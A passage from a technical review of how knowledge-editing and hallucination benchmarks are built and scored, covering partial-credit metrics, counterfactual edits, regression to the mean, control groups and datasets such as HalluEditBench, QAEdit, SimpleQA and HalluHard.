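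This changes what k means. If every gold answer has four tokens and a model gets two of them right each time, its pre-edit accuracy is 50%, even though it has not answered one question correctly. If an edit then gets three tokens right in every answer, P rises to 75% and the formula gives a repair rate of 50%, although all the answers are still wrong. Partial credit can therefore exaggerate both how much the model knew and how much the edit repaired.

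Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) measured the first effect in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*. They tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on ZsRE without editing it. It scored 27.8% when they matched tokens, but 6.6% when they let it write freely and looked for the right answer in the text. If the same ratio held for Llama2-7B, its 37.49% on ZsRE would correspond to about 9% of the questions. The contamination that Huang and colleagues found may therefore be much smaller than their table suggests.

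Partial credit also weakens the lower bound for ROME. If the target sentences in WikiBio were 25 tokens long and each edited answer got one token wrong, the score would be 96%, about what ROME achieved. ROME's 89.4% is a repair rate for tokens, and the share of sentences it fully repaired could be far lower.

A score of 100% is more reliable. If the right token is the most probable one at every position, given the right tokens before it, then greedy decoding picks the right first token, then the right second token, and so on to the end. Teacher forcing and free generation must therefore agree on the whole gold answer for the same prompt. Yang and colleagues observed this with FT-M on Llama-3-8b, which scored 1.000 under both when the question came without instructions. FT-M's perfect scores show that the edited model can produce every gold answer in response to the exact question used in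 the test, but not what it writes after the gold answer or how it responds to another wording.

Partial credit remains common. *HoReN* (2026), which presents a new editing method, lets the model generate freely but stops it at the length of the gold answer and counts the fraction of matching tokens. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes teacher forcing as widely used in evaluations of knowledge editing. To measure k, s and d, a study must judge each answer as a whole, using the same rule before and after the edit.

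### Counterfactual edits

Another way to obtain a low baseline is to teach the model something false, as Meng and colleagues did with CounterFact. Pohl and colleagues explain that ZsRE was too easy because unedited models often gave high scores to the answers that the edits were supposed to introduce. Using made-up answers makes this less likely, because a model is unlikely to have learned them in training. In one CounterFact item, the composer Leonardo Balada worked in Pittsburgh, and the edit changes the city to Paris.

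Using invented answers avoids the contamination problem. If almost no model would answer "Paris" without the edit, then k is close to zero and P is close to the share of edits that succeeded. Researchers can also invent as many new answers as they like.

Inserting a false fact into a model is weaker evidence that a method can repair errors than correcting a mistake the model has been shown to make. A counterfactual edit usually overwrites something the model had right, while a repair replaces a mistake or fills a gap, and one may be easier than the other. A new fact that overwrites a well-learned one has to compete with a strong association, which could make the edit harder. But the model may also represent a famous subject in more detail than an obscure one, which could make the edit easier.

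The choice of subjects widens this difference. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* describes a dataset of counterfactual edits, drawn from Wikidata, whose subjects all have some of the most viewed pages on Wikipedia. The dataset's makers chose popular subjects because models often have not learned facts about obscure ones, which leaves nothing to modify. This is sensible for a test of overwriting, but it excludes many of the facts that a model is likely to get wrong, which a test of repair should include.

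Whether an edited fact is true also affects what follows from the edit. A model taught that Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist may have been trained on other text that fits, such as articles about his earlier work there, while a model taught the false claim that Balada worked in Paris has been trained on text that contradicts it. If the second model fails a follow-up question about Balada's career, the editing method may be at fault, or the model may be drawing on the many true facts it learned before the edit.

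A false target also doesn't guarantee that the model would fail the test before the edit. CounterFact counts an edit as a success when the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one. A model that knows nothing about Balada could prefer Paris before any edit, so researchers still have to check the unedited model. An edit can also pass without changing the model's answer, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the original, and a third answer could be more probable than both. Pohl and colleagues found that MEMIT came first among four editing methods on GPT-J by this measure, third when they judged the text the model wrote, and last when they matched tokens.

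### Why one wrong answer is not enough

The direct solution is to ask the model first and keep only the questions it gets wrong. Huang and colleagues did this, so the pre-edit accuracy on their main questions is 0%. With k at zero, the formula reduces to P = s. However, the zero is a result of the selection, and a single wrong answer may be partly due to chance.

Statisticians call this problem regression to the mean. In the 1880s Francis Galton noticed that the children of very tall parents tended to be tall, but less so than their parents. When chance contributes to extreme results, a group selected for those results will, on average, be less extreme when measured again.

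Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions. On half of them, the model has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly each time it is asked, and on the other half it has no chance. In the first round, it gets about 300 right and 700 wrong. The wrong answers come from all 500 questions it can't answer and about 200 of the others. If the researcher asks those 700 again without changing anything, the model gets about 0.6 × 200 = 120 of them right, or 17.1%. If the researcher had edited the model between the two rounds, they would have credited the edit with repairing 120 hallucinations.

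The opposite happens with the 300 questions the model first got right. When asked again, it gets only 60% of them right, so an edit with no effect would seem to have damaged 40%. The two errors cancel in the total, which stays at 30%. Overall accuracy can therefore look steady while the repair and damage rates estimated from single answers are both badly wrong.

Asking each question several times before selecting it removes most of the questions the model failed only by chance. If a question has to fail n times in a row to be selected, the share of borderline questions among those selected is 0.4ⁿ / (0.4ⁿ + 1), and the share of selected questions answered correctly on the next attempt is 0.6 times that.

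| Failures required | Borderline questions among those selected | Right when asked again, with no fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 17.1% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

These figures depend on the invented chances, and other values are less favourable. If the model had a 0.1 chance of answering each borderline question correctly, it would correctly answer 4.7% of the selected questions when selection required one failure, and 3.7% when it required five. Questions that a model usually gets wrong but occasionally gets right will pass almost any practical number of checks.

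To be useful, a repeated check must also vary the wording or sample at a higher temperature. At a temperature of zero, which Huang and colleagues used, asking the identical question five times amounts to a single check. A question can fail at that setting just because its phrasing made the wrong name slightly more likely than the right one. Huang and colleagues' unedited models got reworded questions right, which suggests that this is common.

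Strict selection also excludes some of the errors that users see, because it keeps only those that a model makes most persistently. In the example, 200 of the 700 first-round errors came from questions that the model could answer, and requiring five failures would remove nearly all of those 200. A repair rate measured on the remaining questions applies to persistent errors and may be lower or higher than the rate for all errors.

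### The uncorrected control group

No number of checks guarantees that the model will keep getting every selected question wrong, so an experiment also has to measure how many it answers correctly without a correction. Just as medical researchers leave some patients untreated, the researcher would randomly divide the selected questions into two groups, edit the facts for only one group, and then ask the model all the questions again in the same way.

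Suppose that, for the 700 questions selected on one failure, 60% of the edited group are answered correctly. Without a control group, the repair rate appears to be 60%. But about 17% of the unedited control group are also answered correctly, so the edit raised accuracy by about 43 points. Substituting the control group's 17.1% for k in the formula, and assuming no damage, gives a repair rate of about 52%.

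Language models allow a better design than medicine does, because the researcher can keep a copy of the unedited model. Each question can then serve as its own control. At the second test, the researcher asks both models each question with the same wording and settings, then sorts the results into four groups: both models right, both wrong, only the edited model right, and only the unedited model right. The last two groups give s and d directly. If answers are sampled, the researcher needs several from each model, or will again mistake chance for repair and damage.

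The study by Pohl and colleagues shows how much a control can change the reading of a result. They scored an unedited model beside four editing methods on every dataset. On RippleEdits, which tests the consequences of an edit, the best editing method on GPT-J scored 53.7% and the unedited model 54.3% when they judged the text the model wrote. Without the control, 53.7% could be read as a modest success. The unedited model probably scored so high because RippleEdits also tests whether old facts survive the edit, and an unedited model answers all of those questions correctly by design. On MQuAKE, whose questions require a model to combine several facts, MEMIT scored 21.1% by token matching and the unedited model 20.4%.

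Comparing the edited model with an untouched copy does not show whether the content of the edit changed the answer, because even an unrelated change to the weights can switch the answer when two are nearly tied. As a second control, researchers could use the same method to edit in an unrelated fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, and then ask who OpenAI's chief scientist is. For in-context editing, they could put an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the prompt. If "Jakub Pachocki" comes up as often after the Space Needle edit as after the real one, the model was already close to giving that answer before the edit.

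## How hallucination datasets are built across domains

Testing a correction requires errors to correct, and many researchers take them from an existing dataset. The origin of those errors partly determines what a study can conclude. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts datasets into three groups. Natural datasets contain errors from ordinary model output. Semi-natural datasets contain errors produced under conditions that researchers set up to make errors more likely. Synthetic datasets contain errors that someone wrote or inserted on purpose.

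### Where the errors come from

RAGTruth, which Niu and colleagues published in 2024, is a natural dataset. They gave several language models source text and ordinary tasks, such as answering a question from retrieved passages or summarising a news article, and collected nearly 18,000 responses. Annotators compared each response with its source and marked the words the source did not support. They recorded whether the marked words contradicted the source or added something it did not mention, and whether the error was obvious or subtle.

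RAGTruth records errors that the models made naturally, so it can show how often and in what ways these models went wrong on these tasks. Belikova and Rykov caution that the rate and form of natural errors may vary a lot between models and settings. RAGTruth also counts unsupported statements that are true, so its rates don't measure how much content is non-factual.

Rykov and colleagues built PsiloQA, a semi-natural dataset, in 2025. GPT-4o wrote questions and gold answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages, and other models answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the gold answer and the passage, and marked the words that were wrong.

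This produces many real model errors with little effort, but Belikova and Rykov warn that such datasets overrepresent the kind of errors that the chosen condition causes. This matters more for studies of retrieval-augmented generation, where a missing passage is an artificial handicap, than for studies of parametric knowledge, where models normally answer without one. In a test of corrections, the bigger worry is that GPT-4o supplied both the gold answers and the labels, so its mistakes could enter at either step.

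Li and colleagues built most of HaluEval (2023) from synthetic hallucinations, which they asked ChatGPT to write. For each of the 10,000 questions in the question-answering part, they gave ChatGPT a supporting passage and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer. They generated more than one candidate and had ChatGPT pick the one that would be hardest to recognise as false. HaluEval also includes ChatGPT's ordinary responses to 5,000 user queries, which Li and colleagues hired people to label.

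The synthetic part of HaluEval pairs each question with a right and a wrong answer, which is convenient for testing whether a detector can tell them apart. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers on instruction, given the right ones, and a detector may learn to recognize how they were written. For example, if the wrong answers tend to be longer, a detector can score well just by measuring length. This part of HaluEval is also the least useful of these datasets for testing corrections, because its wrong answers are not evidence that any model would give them when asked the question.

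### Responses, claims and spans

An evaluator can label a whole response, each claim in it, or the exact span of text that is wrong. This choice can change the score even when the text and its errors stay the same.

Suppose each claim a model makes has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. A response with 20 claims then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one error. If evaluators count the responses that contain an error, a model that writes longer answers will look worse, even if it is just as accurate per claim.

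Counting claims is difficult because evaluators must decide where one claim ends and the next begins. For example, only the year is wrong in the sentence "Marie Curie and her husband won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904". An evaluator who treats the sentence as one claim gets an error rate of 100%, while one who splits it into her prize, his prize and the year gets 33%. Belikova and Rykov conclude that results from different splitting rules are not directly interchangeable.

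Labelling spans shows where the error is, but people disagree about its boundaries. Suppose a model writes "The chief scientist is Ilya Sutskever" about OpenAI today. One annotator might mark only the name, which is 14 characters long, and another might mark the whole sentence, which is 37. Both have found the same error. If a detector marks only the name and the reference is the whole sentence, its score depends on the metric:

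- Exact matching gives 0, because the boundaries differ.
- Character F1 gives 0.55. It combines the share of the detector's marked text that is also in the reference (14 out of 14 characters) with the share of the reference that the detector found (14 out of 37).
- A containment measure that Belikova and Rykov propose gives 1, because the detector's span lies inside the reference span.

Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual dataset, keeps each annotator's markings separate, so it can be used to measure how often annotators disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared annotators on 154 English examples. Of the 6,280 pairs of annotations that differed, 1,403 (22.3%) were nested, meaning that one annotator's markings lay inside the other's and had the same number of separate pieces. The annotators in these pairs probably saw the same error and disagreed only about its extent.

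They then treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored that annotator against a reference made up of everything the others had marked. The average score was 0.071 with exact matching, 0.568 with character F1 and 0.750 with containment. Marking a single character inside each reference span gave a perfect containment score while covering only 3.1% of the text the annotators had marked, so they recommend reporting containment beside a measure of overlap.

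When an answer is a single name, the three units are nearly the same, so short factual questions are convenient for testing corrections. Trivia is the obvious source of such questions.

### General trivia

TriviaQA, from 2017, contains about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts. It took the questions and answers from quiz websites, then searched for web pages and Wikipedia articles that contained the answers. The gold answers are therefore only as accurate as the quiz writers' knowledge, and some are now out of date. The supporting pages are even less reliable, because a page can contain the words of an answer without confirming it.

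OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) is smaller and more carefully checked, with 4,326 questions. Human trainers wrote questions with one short answer that should not change over time, and aimed for questions that OpenAI's models of the time got wrong. A second trainer answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions where the two answers matched. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

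Errors in 3% of a dataset's gold answers matter much more when a model gets nearly every question right than when it fails most of them. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search scored 95.1%, which leaves 4.9% of the questions as apparent errors. If the model answered the faulty questions correctly and was marked wrong, they would account for about three fifths of those errors. Editing the model to match the gold answers on these questions would then replace true answers with false ones, and each replacement would be scored as a repair.

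Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a revision of SimpleQA, in 2025. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates and correcting wrong gold answers. It is a better starting point than the original for a study that corrects a strong model, although the smaller set also yields fewer of the model's errors to work on.

### Encyclopedic facts

Fixed question sets can also end up in the training data of later models. Bang and colleagues found that this had happened to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and that some of its gold answers were wrong. In their own test, HalluLens, they write new questions for every evaluation.

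The dataset starts from 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages, sorted into ten groups by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links. Centrality is a proxy for how often a subject appears in training data. Five hundred pages are drawn at random from each group, and one section is chosen from each page. A language model writes a question that the section can answer without further context, such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" In a separate step, the model takes the answer from the section. Questions are discarded if the section can't answer them or if the answer is longer than ten words, and the process repeats until there are 5,000 questions.

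Bang and colleagues checked a subset and found that 97.2% of the gold answers were correct. At that rate, a full set would contain about 140 wrong answers. Scoring adds more errors. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, judges whether each response matches the gold answer, and it was right about 95.6% of the time. These error rates are tolerable for comparing models, and the results were stable, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point over three runs. But the rates are high enough that a person should look at the items when checking individual errors.

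A researcher testing a correction has to save one set of generated questions and use it both before and after the edit. With a fresh set each time, the two scores would cover different facts.

Across the ten groups, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on questions from less central pages, while the Llama and Claude models refused more often on the least central ones. A dataset drawn only from famous subjects would miss much of both effects.

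HalluLens also includes 250 prompts that ask for at least a paragraph. A program splits each response into claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. On average, about 29% of GPT-4o's claims lacked support, while 45% of its attempted short answers were wrong. This difference doesn't show that GPT-4o is more accurate when it writes at length, because the long prompts come only from the more central half of the pages and don't specify which facts to mention.

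### Law, medicine and code

In law and medicine, the facts needed to answer a question are often in long documents, and a useful answer may need several paragraphs. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test models in conversations of this kind. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, medical guidelines and academic research, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI tools for legal research. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from guidelines available before 2023, such as those from Britain's NICE. It wrote the research questions from abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Experts reviewed the generated questions.

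A model answers the opening question, and a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources. For the three subjects other than programming, a program extracts claims from the responses, samples up to five per response, and searches for the cited sources. It reads their full text, including PDFs, because an older checker, SAFE, read only search-result snippets and could miss evidence deep in a document. A claim counts as a hallucination if its citation is wrong or the source does not support it.

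Code rarely comes with citations, so GPT-5-mini judges the whole response instead. It looks for nonexistent software packages and invented functions or options. One invented function is enough to mark the entire response as a hallucination.

The scores that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026 are averages over the four subjects:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
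| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | – |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | – |

The table shows results from early 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%, but its rate on code rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

On research questions without search, 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference, and 83.9% contained details that the cited source did not support. Some of those details may be true and appear in a different paper, so these rates don't measure how many statements are false. A lawyer who needs the cited source to support the claim would rightly count true details with the wrong citation as failures, but they are not hallucinations under the non-factual definition. Correcting them would require changing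 the citation, and possibly nothing else.

The automatic judge is reasonably good, at least on research questions. Two postgraduates each spent around ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten responses. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgments about content, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%. With so few claims, the margin of error on the 87.9% is about six percentage points either way.

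The follow-up questions make HalluHard more realistic but its errors harder to interpret. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first response came up again later in the conversation. By then the mistake was in the prompt, so the model may have been copying its own text rather than drawing on parametric knowledge. Asking the question again in a new conversation rules out this copying, which matters to anyone trying to correct parametric knowledge. On code, the hallucination rate fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

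Medical datasets also use other sources for the correct answers. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Med-HALT, which includes fake questions and a task in which the model must give the title of a paper from its number in the PubMed database. The database provides a definitive answer, but few doctors need a chatbot to remember PubMed numbers, so failing this task is weak evidence about the quality of the model's medical advice.

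*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics across law, health, software engineering, business, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private and compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models had memorised the public questions.

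As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. On the easier original set, the best accuracy had been 57% for GPT-5.5 and later 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis also gives Fable 5.2 the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The model therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the two lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate only over the questions a model does not answer correctly, so Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly.

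### Questions in Arabic

Most of these datasets are in English, and translated versions would not test knowledge of other cultures. For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) asked native Arabic speakers to write questions and added a few translated from TruthfulQA. One question is which Saudi city has a name that refers to an elderly woman. The answer is Jeddah, whose name resembles the Arabic word for grandmother.

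The dataset began as 1,500 questions, each linked to a source such as Wikipedia or a government website. Its builders removed 347 that were duplicates or had other faults, such as ambiguity or conflicting answers in reliable sources. They then asked 17 language models the remaining 1,153 and kept only the 327 that at least three models got wrong. They used these failures to identify features that tend to cause errors, including similar names, exact numbers and false assumptions. They then wrote another 500 questions with these features, without looking at how particular models responded, which brought the total to 827.

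People labelled all 14,059 answers from the 17 models, which avoids the errors of an automatic judge. The gold answers still have weak points. Bang and colleagues found mistakes in TruthfulQA, and these can survive translation into Arabic unless someone catches them. Alansari and Luqman left out law because it differs so much between Arab countries that a question might not have a single right answer. HalluScore also includes questions such as "What is the color of happiness?", which test whether a model recognises a matter of opinion but are of little use for testing factual corrections.

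*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) used this dataset and HalluTruthQA in a competition to detect hallucinations automatically. HalluTruthQA has 4,000 questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, with expert-verified gold answers and answers from one Arabic model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct. Contestants could use models of up to 13 billion parameters but could not search the web. The best system scored 0.772 on new questions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it would rate a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one about 77% of the time. On answers from models absent from the training data, the best score was 0.767. A detector of this quality could help someone decide which answers to check first, but it could not replace checking them against gold answers.

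### Why the rates differ so widely

Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to more than 80%, and much of the variation comes from differences between the tests. According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 family had a rate of around 1% without web search on LongFact, a test of long answers. GPT-5-thinking, also without search, had a rate of 64.8% on HalluHard.

| Test | Model | Rate | Share of |
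|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-5 family, no search | about 1% | claims |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking, with search | 4.9% | questions not answered correctly |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 12% | all questions |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | claims, or whole responses for code |
| HalluLens, short questions | GPT-4o | 45% | attempted questions |
| HalluHard | GPT-5-thinking, no search | 64.8% | claims, or whole responses for code |

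Some of the difference between LongFact and HalluHard comes from their subjects. LongFact's questions cover well-documented topics, while half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations. The rest comes largely from what counts as an error. A claim passes on LongFact if a web search finds support for it anywhere, but HalluHard requires the support to be in the source the model named, so a true claim that passes on LongFact could fail on HalluHard.

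Selecting for hard questions also raises the measured hallucination rates. OpenAI's trainers looked for questions that models failed, Artificial Analysis removed the easy ones, and Alansari and Luqman dropped 72% of their cleaned questions because too few models got them wrong. Hard questions help a test separate strong models from weak ones. But a 30% rate on such a test does not mean that 30% of what the model tells ordinary users is false, because they do not choose their questions for difficulty.

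How readily a model abstains also depends on the kind of question. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about ones they had invented. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure paper, which makes it more likely to guess, but none of an invented one. If so, a test built from made-up names would make models look more cautious than they are with real but obscure facts. Those are also the facts that a correction could teach the model, since an invented artwork has no real painter.

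### Errors belong to the model that made them

Each label in these datasets applies to a particular answer from a particular model. In RAGTruth, the marked words are in responses that the chosen models wrote in or before 2024. A different model given the same article will write a different summary, possibly with other errors or none, so the old labels do not apply to it.

A question with a gold answer is easier to reuse, but the next model may not fail it. Alansari and Luqman required only three of 17 models to fail each of their first 327 questions, so as many as 14 could have answered any one of them correctly. Newer models are also likely to get many of the old questions right. Based on its AA-Omniscience results, Claude Fable 5.2 would answer about 790 of 1,000 such questions correctly and 120 wrongly, and would abstain or give a partial answer on the other 90.

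The overall score does not show which 120 questions the model got wrong, and another model with the same accuracy might fail on a different 120. So an existing dataset can supply questions, but not a list of the mistakes the model being corrected will make.

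## Building a dataset from one model's own errors

To list a particular model's mistakes, researchers have to question that model and keep its wrong answers. HalluEditBench (Huang et al., ICLR 2025) and QAEdit (Yang et al.) each do this for three models. HalluEditBench starts from a database of facts, and QAEdit starts from questions that other people had written. In both datasets, some answers listed as errors may not be hallucinations.

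### HalluEditBench, one triple at a time

Huang and colleagues began by downloading 143,557 triples from Wikidata. These cover 26 topics, such as countries and brands, with at least 100 triples each. The topics fall into nine domains: art, business, entertainment, events, geography, health, people, places and technology. One of the triples is

(Trinidad and Tobago, highest point, El Cerro del Aripo).

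The next step removes every triple that has the same subject and relation as another triple but a different object. Canada has diplomatic relations with both India and Greece, so this step removes both (Canada, diplomatic relation, India) and (Canada, diplomatic relation, Greece). If either had stayed, the question would have been "What country has diplomatic relation with Canada?", and a correct answer such as "Japan" would not have matched the gold answer. The Trinidad triple passes this uniqueness filter because its subject and relation appear with only one object.

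Fixed rules then turn each remaining triple into a question, with the object as the gold answer. The Trinidad triple becomes "What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?" The rules sometimes produce clumsy English, such as "Who was Fiat founded by?", for which the gold answer is Giovanni Agnelli.

Huang and colleagues put the questions to each model at a temperature of zero and compared the responses with the gold answers. Llama3-8B named "Pierreport Hill" as the highest point, so the question went on that model's list. The edit that would correct it is

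e = (Trinidad and Tobago, highest point, Pierreport Hill, El Cerro del Aripo).

Here the old object is this model's own wrong answer.

This produced 12,619 errors for Llama2-7B, 13,210 for Llama3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-v0.3-7B. Huang and colleagues then sampled about 2,000 per model, covering every topic and domain. That is plenty for an overall score, but less so for individual topics. If the sample were spread evenly, each topic would have about 77 questions, and a topic score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

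Finally, GPT-4o wrote more questions about each sampled fact, and the researchers inspected them by hand. Some ask for the same fact in another form, such as "Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?" Others build on it in up to six steps, starting with the mountain range that contains the highest point. GPT-4o supplied the answers to these longer questions, so they aren't based on Wikidata. It also slightly changed the model's wrong answer, to "Pierrepont Hill", so one of the new questions asks about a name the model had not given.

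### QAEdit and its three sources

QAEdit contains 19,249 questions. Of these, 3,610 come from the test portion of Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google. Another 11,313 come from TriviaQA, and the remaining 4,326 make up all of SimpleQA. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and its gold answer is Horacio Coppola.

Methods like ROME require the subject of each question as well as the question and answer, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify the subject, here "Grete Stern", and reword the question as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" They also added an unrelated question from ZsRE to each item to check whether an edit changes other answers. They then tested edits only on questions that the unedited model had answered incorrectly.

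| Model family | Errors found for HalluEditBench | Questions failed in QAEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 12,619 | 12,715 (66%) |
| Llama 3, 8B | 13,210 | 10,467 (54%) |
| Mistral, 7B | 14,366 | 10,213 (53%) |

Llama 2 has the fewest errors in one column and the most in the other. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Mistral model, v0.3, while Yang and colleagues used v0.1, a base model. The two groups also tested different facts, and differences in how they judged answers could have changed the order too. Huang and colleagues do not report how many questions remained after the uniqueness filter, so their counts can't be converted into error rates.

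### A database or a set of questions

Wikidata is a practical source of facts for testing knowledge editing. Its facts are already stored as triples, so nobody has to guess the subject. A program can also detect when a question has several recorded answers, which is much harder with free-text questions. Researchers can rerun the query to get newer facts or more of them. Strong models require more facts because they make fewer errors. If a model answers 12% of questions wrongly, researchers need about 17,000 questions to collect 2,000 errors.

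A fact's presence in Wikidata is weak evidence that anyone would ask a chatbot about it. Natural Questions is better in this respect because its questions come from real searches, but real searches can be messy. For example, QAEdit includes "Which is the ring finger for male in India?", and it is hard to say what a correct answer would be.

Bang and colleagues write new questions to avoid ones that have leaked into training data. Leaked questions are a smaller problem for a list of errors than for a ranking of models, because a model that has memorised the answer to a leaked question will answer it correctly, and the question will not be added to the list.

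Neither source is better for every purpose. QAEdit is more informative about questions people ask, and HalluEditBench gives cleaner inputs for an editing method.

### When a right answer counts as an error

Huang and colleagues say only that they identified hallucinations by "comparing LLM-generated responses with the answers". They don't give the rule for a match or explain how they handled responses like "I don't know", either in the paper or in its appendices. They put their code, results and data on a project website in October 2024, so anyone who reuses the dataset should first determine the rule from the code.

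The rule matters because the same fact can be written in many ways. El Cerro del Aripo, for example, is also called Mount Aripo. A program that requires identical text would reject "Mount Aripo", and would also reject a full sentence containing the gold answer. A program that searches the response for the gold answer would accept the sentence but still reject "Mount Aripo". It could also check the alternative names that Wikidata stores for many of its entries.

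Yang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as a judge in their question-answering tests, and report that it agrees with people better than exact matching does. In one example from its instructions, the gold answer is "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama", and "sasha and malia obama" counts as correct. This solves most problems of spelling and word order. The instructions also require the judge to reject an answer that repeats itself, even if every repetition is right. That makes sense for an edited model, since users don't want repetitive answers. But Yang and colleagues probably used the same judge to find the original failures, so some of those failures could be correct answers that the model kept repeating. Mistral v0.1 is the most likely to do this because it is a base model.

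The judge also has only two grades, correct and incorrect, so it will almost certainly mark an abstention as incorrect. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, answered 44% of world-knowledge questions correctly and 44% wrongly, and declined the other 12%. A two-grade judge would list 56% of these responses as errors, and about a fifth of the list would be abstentions. One retrained version of the model declined 61% and answered only 12.8% wrongly, so abstentions would make up 83% of its list. Teaching such a model the missing answers may be useful, but it fills gaps in the model's knowledge rather than correcting hallucinations.

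Changing the judge can also change the count. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites prompts until a chosen model hallucinates, and uses another model to judge whether it did. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge, the rewriting succeeded for 71.4% of prompts meant to cause extrinsic hallucinations and 66.4% of those meant to cause intrinsic ones. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, the figures were 63.0% and 55.0%.

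*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) takes more care with its judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The judge runs at temperature zero, follows a written rubric and gives a short reason before each score, and the study compares its scores with human ratings. In doubtful cases, the judge must choose the lower score. This rule is cautious when scoring an edited model, but when collecting errors it would count doubtful answers as hallucinations, so a judge that builds a dataset should leave them out.

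Even a perfect judge cannot correct for a wrong gold answer. One QAEdit question asks for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, and the gold answer is the boxer Mary Kom, who joined in 2016. But India's president had nominated the dancer Rukmini Devi Arundale in 1952, and a model that names her is marked wrong.

Other questions have more than one reasonable answer. "Who wrote the song the glory of love?" could refer to Billy Hill's "The Glory of Love" from 1936 or to Peter Cetera's "Glory of Love" from 1986, which Cetera co-wrote. If the model's answer is about a different song from the dataset's answer, the model has at worst misinterpreted the question.

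Wikidata entries can also be out of date. If nobody had yet recorded Pachocki's appointment when Huang and colleagues ran their query, a model that named him would have seemed to hallucinate, and the edit would have changed its answer to "Ilya Sutskever".

Like SimpleQA's faulty gold answers, matching errors matter more as models improve. If a matching rule wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers, a model that answers 30 of 100 questions correctly will have about one false error listed alongside 70 real ones. A model that answers 90 correctly will have about 2.7 false errors alongside 10 real ones, so about a fifth of its list of errors will be correct answers.

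### What the uniqueness filter leaves out

The uniqueness filter prevents many false errors, but it also removes whole kinds of facts, such as people's children, films' actors and countries' neighbours, because these questions often have several right answers. Models make mistakes about these facts too. A model that says Portugal borders France, for example, is wrong. Researchers could keep such questions by accepting any object on Wikidata's list, as long as the list is complete. The edit is harder to handle, since the notation has room for only one new object.

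The filter may also remove facts that have changed. Wikidata often keeps former holders of a post, with their start and end dates. If a query returns both Sutskever and Pachocki as OpenAI's chief scientist, the filter discards both, and the dataset loses the standard example of an outdated answer. A query can ask for current values only, but Huang and colleagues do not say whether theirs did. If it did not, HalluEditBench contains fewer outdated facts than its introduction suggests.

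Some questions with several right answers still get through, because the filter counts only the objects listed in Wikidata. Agnelli founded Fiat with other investors, including Emanuele Cacherano di Bricherasio. The triple in HalluEditBench names only Agnelli, so the correct answer "Cacherano di Bricherasio" would be listed as an error. Llama3-8B answered "Vincenzo", which matches none of the founders, so this error is real.

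The filter also works in only one direction. Amazon has one founder, Jeff Bezos, but he founded both Amazon and Blue Origin. HalluEditBench includes reversed questions, which give the object and ask for the subject, and the filter doesn't guarantee that these have a single answer.

### Why each model needs its own list

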